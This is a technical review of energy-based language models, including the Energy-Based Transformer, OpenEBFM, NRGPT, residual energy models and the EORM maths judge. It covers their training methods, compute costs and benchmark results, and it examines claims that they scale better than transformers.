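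Score matching requires continuous data, so it doesn't work on tokens directly. The closest method for text, pseudolikelihood, hides one token and trains the model to predict it from all the others. With only one token hidden, the normalising sum can be computed exactly. But the model is never trained on text with several tokens hidden, so it learns long-range structure poorly. Masked diffusion language models are trained with a random share of the tokens hidden, from one to all of them. They usually predict tokens directly, and their predictions for different hidden tokens need not be consistent with any single energy function.

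### Limiting the low-energy region

LeCun prefers regularised methods, which limit how much of the answer space can have low energy. Lowering the energy around the data then forces it up elsewhere, so training doesn't require choosing wrong answers to push up.

A simple example is k-means clustering, which groups data around k centres. The energy of a point is its squared distance to the nearest centre, so it can be zero at only k points. Training moves the centres towards the data, and points far from all of them have high energy without extra training. Sparse coding allows a wider range of low-energy points. Its energy is the error in rebuilding an example from a dictionary of parts, plus a penalty for using many parts, so only examples that can be rebuilt accurately from a few parts have low energy.

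The same idea applies to models with a latent variable, a hidden quantity that represents whatever x does not determine, such as which way a driver turns at the fork. If the latent variable can hold enough information to describe the whole answer, the model can copy any answer from it and give every answer low energy. Engineers prevent this by limiting the variable to a few values, setting most of its entries to zero or adding noise to it. LeCun's JEPA models, covered in a later section, use similar safeguards.

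According to the lecture notes, regularised methods should cope better with high dimensions than contrastive ones, but the main challenge is choosing how to limit the low-energy region. A poor choice puts low energy in the wrong places. For example, if the data forms three clusters, k-means with k = 2 will probably place one centre between two of them, where there is no data.

### Training through the descent

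The most prominent recent energy-based models of text and puzzles use a fourth approach, which trains the search as well as the energy. Gladstone and colleagues' Energy-Based Transformer works like this:

1. The program starts with a random guess at the answer. For text, the guess is a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, which can change smoothly even though tokens can't.
2. It computes the energy of the guess and moves the guess a small step downhill, and repeats this N times.
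3. It compares the final guess with the true answer, using the same loss as an ordinary language model.
4. It works out how each weight affected the final guess, going back through all N steps, and adjusts the weights.

The energy never appears in the loss. Collapse doesn't help, because a flat energy has no slope and the guess would stay random.

An example in one dimension shows what the fourth step involves. Let the energy be E(y) = ½k(y − c)², where k and c are the weights. Its slope is k(y − c), so a step of size α takes the guess from y₀ to

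y₁ = y₀ − αk(y₀ − c)

Let y₀ = 0, c = 2, k = 1 and α = 0.5, and let the true answer be 3. The guess moves to y₁ = 1, and the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. To improve c, the program needs to know how y₁ changes with c. Since y₁ depends on c only through the slope of the energy, the program has to differentiate that slope with respect to c. The slope is already a derivative, so this gives a second-order gradient. Here, y₁ changes by αk = 0.5 for each unit change in c.

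By the chain rule, the error changes by 2 × (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −2 per unit of c, and a similar calculation gives −4 per unit of k. Subtracting a tenth of its gradient from each weight raises c to 2.2 and k to 1.4. From the same start, the guess now reaches 1.54 and the error falls to about 2.1.

In this example, training can also reach zero loss with the energy's minimum in the wrong place. With c = 6 and k = 1, one step from 0 lands on the correct answer, 3, but the minimum is at 6 and a second step would move the guess to 4.5. Dai and Du warn that training with a fixed number of steps doesn't guarantee that more steps will help. Random starting points rule out this solution, since only c = 3 and k = 2 take every start to 3 in one step. Gladstone and colleagues also randomised the step size and the number of steps, and found that without a random step size, extra steps at inference brought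 almost no benefit.

### The cost of second-order gradients

A full table of second derivatives for a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries. Training needs only the product of this table with one list of numbers, called a Hessian-vector product, which a program can compute without building the table. It computes a gradient, multiplies it by the list to give a single number, and differentiates that number.

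Gladstone and colleagues estimate training compute from N, here the number of weights outside the embedding tables. Per token, a forward pass takes about 2N operations and a backward pass 4N, so ordinary training takes 6N. Energy training adds a second backward pass, for a total of 10N. Their text model also processes both the real token and the current guess at every position, which doubles the total to 20N, or 3.33 times the compute of an ordinary transformer. They used two descent steps in pretraining, which raises the ratio to 6.66.

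This estimate assumes that the second-order pass takes as much compute as an ordinary gradient. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) roughly agrees, estimating that a Hessian-vector product takes about as much compute as two gradient evaluations, including the gradient itself. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) estimates three, based on nine matrix multiplications per layer against three for a gradient. Energy training should fall in between, because its first backward pass needs gradients only for the guess and not for the weights. The same count gives about six multiplications per layer, so each descent step would take about four times as much compute as ordinary training once the extra guesses are included.

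Inference needs no second-order gradients, but each descent step takes a forward and a backward pass, while an ordinary transformer needs only forward passes.

### Unstable steps and false minima

In the one-dimensional example, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − αk, where α is the step size and k is the curvature. With k = 1, a step size of 0.5 halves the distance. A step size of 2.5 multiplies it by −1.5, so after ten steps the guess is about 58 times as far from the minimum as it started. Real energy landscapes have different curvature in different directions, and the curvature changes during training.

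Gladstone and colleagues report that training was often unstable when the step size or number of steps was badly chosen. Their scaling experiments used initial step sizes of 500 for text and 30,000 for video, which shows how arbitrary the units of energy are. Some of their models also stop gradients from passing between steps, which makes training more stable. Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who built a family of energy-based language models called OpenEBFM, used one step of size 300 and left out the random noise because training was more stable without it. That step changes an internal state that helps choose the next token and does not change the answer directly, and because there is only one step, the process is closer to an extra correction than to a search.

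False minima, which are bad answers that the model wrongly gives low energy, remain a problem. Gladstone and colleagues found that, in models trained on little data, choosing the lowest-energy answer out of ten was sometimes worse than choosing out of two, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a false minimum. The effect shrank with more training data. Their method also struggles when one input has many good answers. When they trained a model to draw pictures from captions, it often produced blurred images, which they attribute to training that merges the many pictures matching a caption into one low-energy region.

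Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026, *Energy-Based Reasoners*) reduce several of these problems for small puzzle-solving models. They run several searches from different starting points and train only on the one that comes closest to a valid solution, so the model doesn't have to average several solutions. They also train the search to settle when its answer is correct and to keep moving when it is wrong, though some searches still settled on wrong answers. Unlike earlier researchers, they found that most of their settings carried over from one puzzle to another.

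### One GPU per model

Engineers train large language models by splitting each one across many GPUs (sharding). Pu and colleagues write that the main software for this, FSDP, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed ZeRO, does "not yet readily support" efficient second-order gradients. They could still use many GPUs to process more text at once, but each GPU had to hold a complete copy of the model. So the model had to fit on one Nvidia H200, and their largest has 1.03 billion parameters. Gladstone and colleagues stopped at about 800 million because of limited resources.

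The weights of a billion-parameter model take up only about 4 of an H200's 141 gigabytes of memory. Most of the rest presumably holds the optimiser's state and intermediate results kept for the second backward pass. Engineers could therefore fit somewhat larger models by processing less text at a time or recomputing some results, though training would be slower. The limit comes from software, because second-order gradients can in principle be computed for a model split across several GPUs.

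Later work has reduced the computation these gradients need but has not removed the limit. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote custom GPU code for them and backpropagated through only the last seven of up to 21 steps in each training segment. On hard Sudoku puzzles, their model needed 15% less training computation than GRAM, a recurrent reasoner (a small network that applies the same layers many times) with no energy-based search. On the other puzzles they compared, it needed 1.2 to 3.7 times as much as GRAM, mainly because of the extra searches. But their models have only 1.8 to 7.1 million parameters and fit easily on one GPU, so the work doesn't address sharding. No published work up to early December 2026 seems to have trained a sharded language model through its own energy descent. Comparisons with transformers therefore stop at about a billion parameters, and claims about larger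 models are extrapolations.

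## Do energy-based models learn language better than transformers?

When an energy-based model and a transformer have the same number of weights and train on the same text, the energy-based model sometimes predicts new text slightly better. But it uses several times as much computation, and nobody has shown that it stays ahead when both models get the same amount. The evidence comes mainly from three groups of small models, which apply gradient descent to different things:

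| Model | What moves down the energy | Steps per token | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) | A guess at the next token's probabilities | 2 or 3 in training | Up to about 800 million parameters |
| OpenEBFM | A hidden state that helps choose the next token | 1 | 268 million to 1.03 billion |
| NRGPT | The hidden states of all the tokens | 12 on web text | 90 million on web text |

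### Equal tokens or equal compute

Researchers usually judge a small language model by its perplexity on text outside its training data. A perplexity of 30 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a careful way to compare a new kind of language model with an autoregressive one. For each of several compute budgets, measured in FLOPs (arithmetic operations), researchers train models of many sizes and keep the lowest loss, L. They then fit the curve

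L ≈ e^β × C^α

where C is the compute. The exponent α is negative and describes how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, while β sets the starting level. A new design can have a better exponent and a worse starting level. It then loses at small budgets and wins at large ones, and the crossover point depends on both numbers.

No published work on energy-based language models seems to have done this for both sides. Most comparisons train both models on the same number of tokens, which favours whichever model does more computation per token.

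### How the Energy-Based Transformer learns to use extra steps

An EBT starts with random probabilities over the vocabulary and moves them downhill on a learned energy, and training works back through the whole descent. Gladstone and colleagues trained two versions. They used the more stable version for most of their scaling experiments. For experiments with extra computation at inference, they used another version with four additions to training:

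- **Random step sizes.** Every token gets its own randomly scaled step.
- **A random number of steps.** The descent takes two or three.
- **Noise.** A small random push at each step moves the guess off the direct path, so training also shapes the energy in places that plain descent would never reach.
- **A replay buffer.** The program stores guesses from earlier descents and starts some new ones from there. The model gets practice at the late part of a long descent, and the program doesn't have to store and differentiate the early part.

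They removed each addition in turn and measured how much extra computation then lowered perplexity on a test of closing brackets correctly (BIG-bench Dyck Languages):

| Version | Gain from more steps | Gain from more steps and picking the lowest-energy guess |
|---|---|---|
| All four additions | 7.2% | 18.7% |
| No random step size | −1.5% | 0.2% |
| No random number of steps | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| No noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
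| No replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |

The random step size matters most. The noise and the replay buffer make much less difference to the final result. Without the noise, taking more steps achieves nearly the full gain by itself, and generating several guesses and choosing between them adds nothing. This slightly weakens the argument that the energy is mainly useful as a built-in verifier. These results all come from one small model type on one test.

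### The 35% higher scaling rate

Gladstone and colleagues' main result, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, is that their energy-based model had a scaling rate up to 35% higher than a transformer's. The scaling rate is how fast perplexity falls as some quantity, such as training data, grows. If a transformer's perplexity fell by 10% each time its training data doubled, the perplexity of a model with a 35% higher rate would fall by about 13%.

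Gladstone and colleagues varied six quantities: training data, batch size (the number of passages processed together), depth, width, parameters and FLOPs. The EBT had the steeper slope on all six. Its advantage exceeded 30% for data and batch size, but they call it slight for parameters and FLOPs. So the 35% figure is about learning more from each token and doesn't apply to extra compute.

Even as a claim about data, it has a weakness, because the data experiments kept the model small and fixed. In the largest one, a model with 49 million parameters outside its embedding tables was trained on about 131 billion tokens (500,000 steps of 256 passages, each 1,024 tokens long). That is over a thousand tokens per parameter, compared with a common rule of thumb of about 20. A transformer that small has probably learned most of what it can long before the end, and an engineer with that much text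 would train a bigger one. The EBT runs its layers at least twice on every token, so it may just have more room to keep improving.

The transformer had advantages too, because Gladstone and colleagues used model shapes and learning rates that earlier work had tuned for ordinary transformers. They expect settings tuned for EBTs to widen the gap.

### Ten times the compute for the same perplexity

According to *Transformers Energized*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, EBTs needed about ten times as many FLOPs as transformers to reach the same perplexity. The article bases this figure on the scaling runs, which used roughly 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. Gladstone and colleagues' estimate in the previous section was lower, at 6.66 times for two descent steps.

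The two figures are compatible because the 6.66 applies only to models of equal size trained on equal amounts of text. If the EBT also predicts slightly worse at that point, it has to train longer or be larger to catch up, and a further factor of about 1.5 would bring the total to ten. The EBT did predict slightly worse in the one direct comparison that Gladstone and colleagues tabulate, with a perplexity of 33.43 on text like its training data against the transformer's 31.36.

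*Transformers Energized* also reports that the EBT improves 3% faster than the transformer as FLOPs increase. If a tenfold increase in compute improves the transformer by one unit, it improves the EBT by 1.03 units. The EBT needs ten times more compute to match the transformer, so at equal compute it starts 1.03 units behind. Each further tenfold increase for both models closes the gap by 0.03 units, so the EBT would catch up after about 34 such increases. Starting from 10²⁰ FLOPs, that would be around 10⁵⁴, far beyond the reach of any computer that anyone could build.

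That calculation is too uncertain to be a forecast. Gladstone and colleagues list five model sizes for these runs and used one random seed, so the true difference in slope could easily be zero or 10%. With a 10% advantage, the crossover would come after 11 tenfold increases; with 35%, it would come after about four. They expect EBTs to outperform transformers at the scale of commercial models, but that would require a slope advantage close to 35% for compute, which their FLOP results don't show.

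### Better scores on unfamiliar text

The same pair of small models also took four tests that differed from their training text. The table gives perplexities, so lower is better.

| Text | Transformer | EBT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out web text | 31.36 | 33.43 |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| BIG-bench elementary maths | 79.8 | 72.6 |
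| BIG-bench Dyck (closing brackets) | 131.5 | 125.3 |

The EBT was about 7% worse on familiar text and 5% to 13% better on three of the four unfamiliar sets. Gladstone and colleagues attribute this to the EBT having learned to check answers as well as produce them. But a perplexity of 43 on school maths problems means that neither model can solve them. The result shows that the EBT predicts this kind of text better, but not whether it reasons any better.

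More computation at inference further reduced the EBT's perplexity on the unfamiliar sets, by up to 29%. The extra computation went to more descent steps and to several guesses per token, from which the program kept the one with the lowest energy. The gain was larger for text further from the training data. Gladstone and colleagues report that the transformer did not improve at all, but it could not have, because repeating the same fixed calculation on the same token gives the same result. A larger transformer that used as much total compute as the EBT with all its steps would have been a more useful comparison. Chain of thought was not a usable comparison either, because models this small don't benefit from it.

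They also found that the gain from choosing between guesses rose during training, from 4–8% to 10–14%. They predicted much larger gains if the trend continued to the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3, about a thousand times their own data. However, the trend appeared only on the bracket-closing test and not on the other benchmarks, and they suggest that perplexity may be an imperfect measure of it.

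### Outside checks

In a blog post, Rudraraju (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers*, wrote that no independent laboratory had replicated the 35% claim ten months after it appeared. (The post also counts GSM8K as a loss for the EBT, which is a misreading, since lower perplexity is better.)

*Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) includes a separately trained EBT with the same number of layers and width as the small models above, and uses it as the baseline for another method. That method generates eight guesses, each taking as much compute as seven forward passes, for a total of 56 passes.

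That EBT is too lightly trained to settle whether the original results hold up. Judging by its training settings, it was trained on about 0.9 billion tokens, compared with about 33 billion for Gladstone and colleagues' model. Gladstone and colleagues had already reported that the ability to benefit from extra computation emerges only with enough data. A fair replication would need as much data as the original and the same unfamiliar tests. Their largest experiment took only about 1,300 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, which would cost a few thousand dollars to rent.

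### Video and images

Gladstone and colleagues also trained EBTs to predict the next frame of a video, using short clips of people handling objects. At smaller sizes the EBT's error was higher than the transformer's, but it fell more than 33% faster as the models grew. The dataset is small, so the models saw the same clips repeatedly, and the experiment measures how well they fit a fixed dataset more than how they would scale with fresh data.

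The image experiments compared the EBT with a diffusion transformer, a standard design for image generators, at removing noise from photographs. Scores are in decibels, and a higher score means the restored image is closer to the original. At the noise level used in training, the EBT scored 27.3 and the diffusion model 26.6. At twice that level, the EBT scored 23.3 with three forward passes, and the diffusion model scored 19.6 with 300. Each EBT pass also needs a backward pass, but the EBT still needed far less computation.

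This result is hard to interpret because the EBT was compared with a diffusion model, which is trained to generate plausible images that can differ from the original in their details. The EBT was trained to get as close as possible to the original image, which is what the score measures. The comparison lacks the natural control, an ordinary network trained to output the clean image directly. So it shows that an EBT is a good denoiser, but not that energy is the reason.

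### OpenEBFM

OpenEBFM, which Pu and colleagues built at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses energy differently. Before each token, the program draws a random vector and feeds it to the transformer with the text so far, and the transformer returns an energy for the combination. The program then moves the vector one step in the direction that lowers the energy and runs the transformer again with the new vector to get the probabilities of the next token.

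The energy therefore depends on the text and the vector but not on any candidate token, so a program can't use it to rank answers as it can with an EBT's energy. The model also takes exactly one step for every token, so, like the transformers it is meant to improve on, it uses the same amount of computation for easy and hard tokens.

Pu and colleagues trained models with 12, 20 and 26 layers on three collections of web text and compared them with GPT-style transformers of the same depth. The table gives the average of 19 question-answering accuracy scores, with GPT first and OpenEBFM second.

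| Training text | 12 layers | 20 layers | 26 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClimbMix | 33.8% / 35.1% | 36.3% / 38.7% | 36.1% / 40.3% |
| DCLM | 36.1% / 36.9% | 39.3% / 42.3% | 39.8% / 44.7% |
| FineWeb | 36.3% / 35.9% | 38.3% / 41.9% | 39.5% / 43.9% |

OpenEBFM's advantage grows with depth on all three collections, from 0.8 points to 4.9 on DCLM. Four of the 19 scores account for almost half of that 4.9-point advantage, and two of the four are versions of HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a short description.

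The GPT and OpenEBFM models may also have been tested on different numbers of questions. On the larger tests, the GPT scores are all multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with a sample of 500 questions, but most of the OpenEBFM scores are not. A sample of that size gives the GPT average a margin of error of about ±1 point. This can't explain a gap of nearly five points, but it could explain the small differences at 12 layers.

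In a second test, the models trained on 9 billion tokens of another web collection and then predicted text from seven new sources. Their scores are in bits per byte, the average number of bits a compression program would need to store each byte of text using the model's predictions. OpenEBFM averaged 1.35 and GPT 1.37. Since a token is usually four or five bytes long, OpenEBFM's perplexity was roughly 6% lower. It did worse than GPT on one of the seven sources, a set of passages from novels. Both beat a masked diffusion language model, which scored 1.44 after two passes through its training data.

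### What OpenEBFM's token savings cost

Pu and colleagues trained OpenEBFM models of several sizes at fixed FLOP budgets, but in those experiments they compared the models only with each other. The comparisons with GPT use equal numbers of tokens, so readers have to estimate how the models would compare at equal compute.

A model with one descent step takes at least 3.33 times the training compute of a transformer of the same size, by Gladstone and colleagues' counting rule. OpenEBFM's figure should be higher, because it also runs the transformer again to choose the token. Pu and colleagues report that on ClimbMix, their 12-, 20- and 26-layer models needed 4.5, 3.5 and 5.1 billion tokens to match GPTs trained on 7 billion. (They also give the savings as 0.67, 1.49 and 2.24 billion tokens, which doesn't agree with those figures.) Even the 20-layer model, the best of the three, trains on half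 as much text at more than three times the compute per token, so it uses at least 1.7 times as much compute in total, and training the GPT for longer would be better when text is plentiful.

The case for OpenEBFM is stronger when text is scarce. An engineer with spare compute but no more data could train a larger GPT on the same text, but the table suggests that this would not match OpenEBFM. On DCLM, the 26-layer GPT has about 2.2 times as many weights in its layers as the 20-layer one, but its accuracy is only half a point higher. The 20-layer OpenEBFM beats both. Although it uses more compute than the 26-layer GPT, this is the best evidence so far that descent on an energy can improve accuracy in a way that enlarging a transformer doesn't.

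The strength of this evidence depends on the GPT baselines. Oddly, they improved little from 20 to 26 layers, and on ClimbMix they got slightly worse. The largest models had only about ten training tokens per parameter, which may have been too few, or the training recipe may have suited them poorly. If a better recipe improved the GPTs, the gap would shrink. Pu and colleagues have released their code and weights, so other groups can check this.

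### NRGPT

Any model that does more computation per token has an advantage, whether or not it uses an energy function. To find out whether energy itself helps, researchers need a control that repeats its computation in the same way but doesn't descend an energy. NRGPT comes closest to providing such a control.

Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, mostly at IBM Research, started from the transformer and looked for an energy function whose slope looks like a transformer layer. An ordinary layer takes the hidden state of each token and adds two corrections to it, one from attention (which brings in information from other tokens) and one from a small feed-forward network. They wrote down an energy with two matching terms, so that one step downhill makes nearly the same two corrections. If g_A is the normalised hidden state of token A, the step is

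x_A ← x_A − η × ∂E_A/∂g_A

where η is a matrix that sets the size and direction of the step. The energy E_A depends only on token A and the tokens before it, so no information leaks back from the future.

NRGPT then runs by taking several steps down a single energy function. All the steps must use the same weights, because different weights would define a different energy function at each step. This makes NRGPT much less flexible than a normal transformer, which has separate weights in every layer.

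Dehmamy and colleagues prove that, with a restricted η, each token's energy eventually falls and settles once the tokens before it have settled. But they found that restricted versions did not necessarily perform best. If η is unrestricted, the model can learn other ways to move the hidden states, and the energy is not guaranteed to fall at every step.

Their control was a recurrent GPT, which also applies a single layer again and again but has no energy. On web text, the three models did as follows (lower is better):

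| Model | Parameters | Loss on unseen text | Equivalent perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT | 124 million | 2.921 | 18.6 |
| Recurrent GPT | 85 million | 3.454 | 31.6 |
| NRGPT | 90 million | 3.467 | 32.0 |

NRGPT and the recurrent GPT perform about equally well, since the gap between them is much smaller than the variation between training runs. Both are far behind the ordinary GPT. Reusing one layer made the models much worse, and making that layer the gradient of an energy function made almost no further difference. The results were similar on a nested arithmetic task with lists of numbers, which the recurrent GPT needed about 23,000 parameters to learn and two versions of NRGPT needed about 24,000 and 30,000.

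Other results are more favourable to NRGPT. On a small collection of Shakespeare's writing, large versions matched the transformers on unseen text and memorised less of the training text. Dehmamy and colleagues also report an advantage on the multiple-choice test MMLU between models with equal numbers of parameters. They acknowledge that NRGPT is more sensitive to its settings, needs slightly more FLOPs than comparable transformers, and has more trouble fitting its training data, which is a drawback on large datasets.

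NRGPT does not directly test the EBT, which keeps separate weights in each layer and refines its answer using an energy computed on top of them. But its results suggest that researchers should compare EBTs with transformers that loop over their layers the same number of times. Gladstone and colleagues discuss these looped transformers but do not compare them with the EBT on language.

### One token at a time

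All three kinds of model still generate text from left to right. An EBT finishes descending for one token, fixes that token, and starts the next from a new random guess. A wrong token stays in the text, as it would with any transformer. So these experiments don't show whether energy-based models avoid compounding errors or plan better, and they don't test the benefit of being able to revise.

LeCun criticizes transformers for spending the same computation on every token, and the evidence that the Energy-Based Transformer avoids this is partial. For easy tokens such as "the" and "but", its energy quickly drops to a low value, while for harder ones such as "fox" and "problem" it stays high and doesn't settle. A program could use this difference to decide when to stop, but the gains that Gladstone and colleagues report come from using more steps or guesses for every token. They also couldn't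 train with more than three steps, because longer descents were unstable.

Testing the other criticisms would require scoring and revising a longer stretch of text at once. Pu and colleagues suggest this as future work and expect it to make long passages more consistent. According to Rudraraju, the EBT team tried something similar with a model that fills in hidden words using the words on both sides, but it collapsed into predicting "the" for every gap.

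### How far the trends can be extended

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, a 405-billion-parameter model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, that took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, roughly 36,000 times the 10²¹ or so used in the largest EBT experiment. OpenEBFM's training runs went up to about 10 billion tokens, 1,500 times fewer than Llama 3's. Today's leading models are larger than Llama 3.

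Researchers in this field often extend trends over that distance, and for transformers it has often worked. But transformer researchers could check their predictions along the way by training a model ten times larger and seeing whether its result fell on the trend line. The EBT's line covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, all at the small end, and extending it to Llama 3 means going more than four further. Gladstone and colleagues cite a survey which found that scaling laws can change with small choices of data and settings.

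Some trends can also reverse in larger models. The EBT's instability with more steps might get worse. Its descent might also find more false minima, though the small-scale results on choosing between guesses suggest it could find fewer. Nobody knows which effect will be larger.

If energy-based models have an advantage over transformers, it is most likely that they learn more from the same amount of text. AI companies are running short of good new text, so a method that learns more from each token could be worth using even if it needs several times the compute. Both the EBT and OpenEBFM results suggest that energy-based models can do this, though the EBT results come from models too small for their data. Researchers could test it by training both kinds of model on the same amount of text with the same FLOPs, making the transformer as large as that compute allows, and repeating the comparison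 at several scales. A billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, so they could start now, without software that splits energy-based models across many GPUs.

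## What happens when an energy function is added to a language model?

Developers can keep an ordinary language model and train a second network to judge what it writes. The combined model gives a text y the probability

p(y) = p_LM(y) × exp(−E(y)) / Z

where p_LM(y) is the language model's own probability and E(y) is an energy that the second network computes from the whole text. Dai and Du call this a residual energy-based model. The energy only has to learn what the language model gets wrong, and if it is zero everywhere, the language model is unchanged.

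In the two-token example from the first section, a model that normalised at each step opened with A 73% of the time, while the whole-text model opened with B 80% of the time. A residual energy of 2.36 for every text that starts with A, and zero for the others, corrects the first model exactly. To sample from the result, a program does three things:

1. It draws several complete texts from the language model.
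2. It computes the energy of each.
3. It picks one at random, with chances proportional to exp(−E).

Suppose the four drafts are AA, AB, BA and AA. Their weights are 0.095, 0.095, 1 and 0.095, so the program returns BA 78% of the time, close to the correct 76%, without computing Z. However, all four drafts start with A about 29% of the time. The program then can't return BA, whatever the energy function, because it can only choose from the language model's drafts.

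### Judging whole passages

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, trained the energy function with noise-contrastive estimation, using the language model itself as the source of noise. Because p_LM appears in both the combined model and the noise distribution, it cancels, and training reduces to teaching a classifier to tell human text from the model's. The language model also supplies negative examples that resemble real text, and getting these is the hard part of contrastive training. A companion paper, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020), reports that classifiers could easily recognise the output of that period's best language models, so the classifier had plenty to learn.

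The team gave each model 120 tokens of a text and measured how well it predicted the next 40. These are the results on unseen news articles for the deeper of two sets of models:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 203 million | 14.9 |
| Larger language model | 408 million | 13.9 |
| Language model + energy that reads left to right | 406 million | 13.8 |
| Language model + energy that reads in both directions | 406 million | 12.4 |

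An energy function that processed text from left to right was barely better than a larger language model. Nearly all the gain came from using the words on both sides of each token. A next-token model can't do this because the words to the right include the one it has to predict. Human raters also preferred the two-way version to the larger language model in 56% of comparisons.

Generating text with this method takes a lot of computation. Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 drafts for each continuation, or 400,000 tokens to produce 40, although a computer can generate the drafts in parallel. The number of drafts needed also grows quickly with length. If one draft in ten is good over 40 tokens, and each stretch of 40 is independent, only one in ten billion is good over 400. Generating the text in chunks of 40 tokens and choosing the best draft of each would need only about ten drafts per chunk,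 and Deng and colleagues suggested generating in chunks as future work. But the program couldn't return to an earlier chunk, so it would lose part of the advantage of judging the whole text.

### Judging one token at a time

In *MonArc*, Klein applies the energy function to single tokens instead of whole passages. The language model proposes several candidates for the next token. The same transformer then processes each candidate as if it were already part of the text and gives it an energy, which the program uses to choose between them. Training takes much less computation this way, because one pass through the model provides a wrong candidate at every position.

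Klein also found a simple way to handle the partition function Z, which is to leave it out of the gradient. This is the same as adding Z − log Z to the ordinary loss. That term is smallest when Z equals 1, so training keeps Z near 1 and the program can ignore it.

In a test with 163 million parameters and 50 billion training tokens, MonArc needed about half as much text as an ordinary language model to reach the same loss. Training took about 2.3 times as long per token on short texts, so the two used roughly the same compute. On long texts it took up to four times as long, so MonArc would probably need more compute. This is better than the Energy-Based Transformer's tenfold disadvantage in the previous section, but both models learned more from each token without learning more from each unit of compute.

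Adding the method to an existing model may be more useful. Klein trained a 430-million-parameter language model on 50 billion tokens, then continued training it with and without an energy component for another 10 billion. The ordinary model improved very slowly, while the copy with the energy component made clear progress. However, the evidence consists of loss curves from one developer's experiments, and Klein ran no reasoning benchmarks.

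### Language models as judges

The language model can also score candidate text. Masked diffusion models start from hidden tokens and fill in many at once, but they choose each one independently. If two neighbouring blanks are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles", such a model will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

Xu, Geffner and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation*, correct this with a residual energy at each step. As *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) sets out, the program draws several complete drafts from the diffusion model, scores them, picks one by weight and uses it to take the next step. One version needs no new training. Its energy is

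E = −log p_AR(y) + log p_diff(y)

where p_AR is the probability an autoregressive model gives the complete draft and p_diff is the diffusion model's probability. Multiplying p_diff by exp(−E) leaves p_AR, so the program is sampling from the autoregressive model, with the diffusion model supplying drafts. An autoregressive model is slow to write a text but can score a finished one in a single pass.

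Xu and colleagues report up to 49% better generative perplexity, a measure of how predictable the output is to another language model, than the strongest diffusion baseline with the same number of steps. At equal quality, sampling was 1.3 times faster. This version approached the perplexity of autoregressive models but could at best match them, because an autoregressive model defines its target. A second version avoids this limit by training its own two-way energy function.

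*Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion* (Kathuria and Kumar, 2026) also builds the energy function from pretrained language models. The function guides Glauber dynamics, a method from statistical physics that changes one element at a time according to the state of the rest. The system outperformed earlier diffusion language models and was competitive with autoregressive models of similar size.

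### A small judge for mathematics

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*, trained an energy function called EORM to choose among complete solutions to mathematics problems. Shekhar (2026), in *Energy Based Models*, a set of slides, gives its size as 55 million parameters, 127 times smaller than typical reward models. (The settings that Jiang and colleagues list include a width of 4,096, which would imply about 600 million. This is probably a slip, since a width of 768 would give about 56 million.)

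Five language models wrote about 15 million solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The only label on each solution was whether its final answer was right. For every pair of a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, the loss is

log(1 + exp(E(right) − E(wrong)))

If the right solution has an energy of 1 and the wrong one 3, the loss is 0.13. With the energies swapped, it is 2.13. At test time, a language model writes 256 solutions and EORM picks the one with the lowest energy. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, then MATH.

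| Model writing the solutions | Alone | With EORM | With EORM trained only on the other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.9% / 12.9% | 91.0% / 48.8% | 76.0% / 23.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6% / 28.9% | 90.7% / 63.7% | 76.6% / 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5% / 63.4% | 92.8% / 65.8% | 90.2% / 63.8% |

The last column shows the results when Jiang and colleagues left Llama 3's solutions out of the training data. The gain on GSM8K vanished, and the gain on MATH fell from 35 points to 23. (Their text reports a large GSM8K gain because it mistakenly uses Mistral's score of 42.9% as the baseline.) EORM had therefore learned, in part, patterns specific to the models whose solutions it was trained on, and a developer might have to retrain it for each new model.

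The 90.7% also needs a better baseline. The main comparison is with models that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematics, the best of which scored 90.3% and 58.8% on a Llama 3 base. Such scores normally come from one answer per question, while EORM chose from 256. The natural control is a majority vote over the same solutions, which needs no trained judge, but the main results don't include one.

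*Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how voting would do without an energy function. With Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly newer model, combining the answers from ten chains of thought gave 90.4% accuracy on GSM8K, against 79.6% for one chain. The paper describes the procedure as voting but also labels it "pass@N", which often means that at least one of N attempts was right, an easier test. If it was voting, most of EORM's gain on GSM8K can be achieved without an energy function. The gain on MATH looks more substantial, but there is no comparable figure for it.

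### Energy or reward?

EORM's energy is a reward with its sign reversed, so picking the answer with the lowest energy is ordinary best-of-N selection. Its loss is the one developers commonly use to train reward models on human preferences. Jiang and colleagues describe EORM as an advanced kind of outcome reward model, which learns from whether final answers are right.

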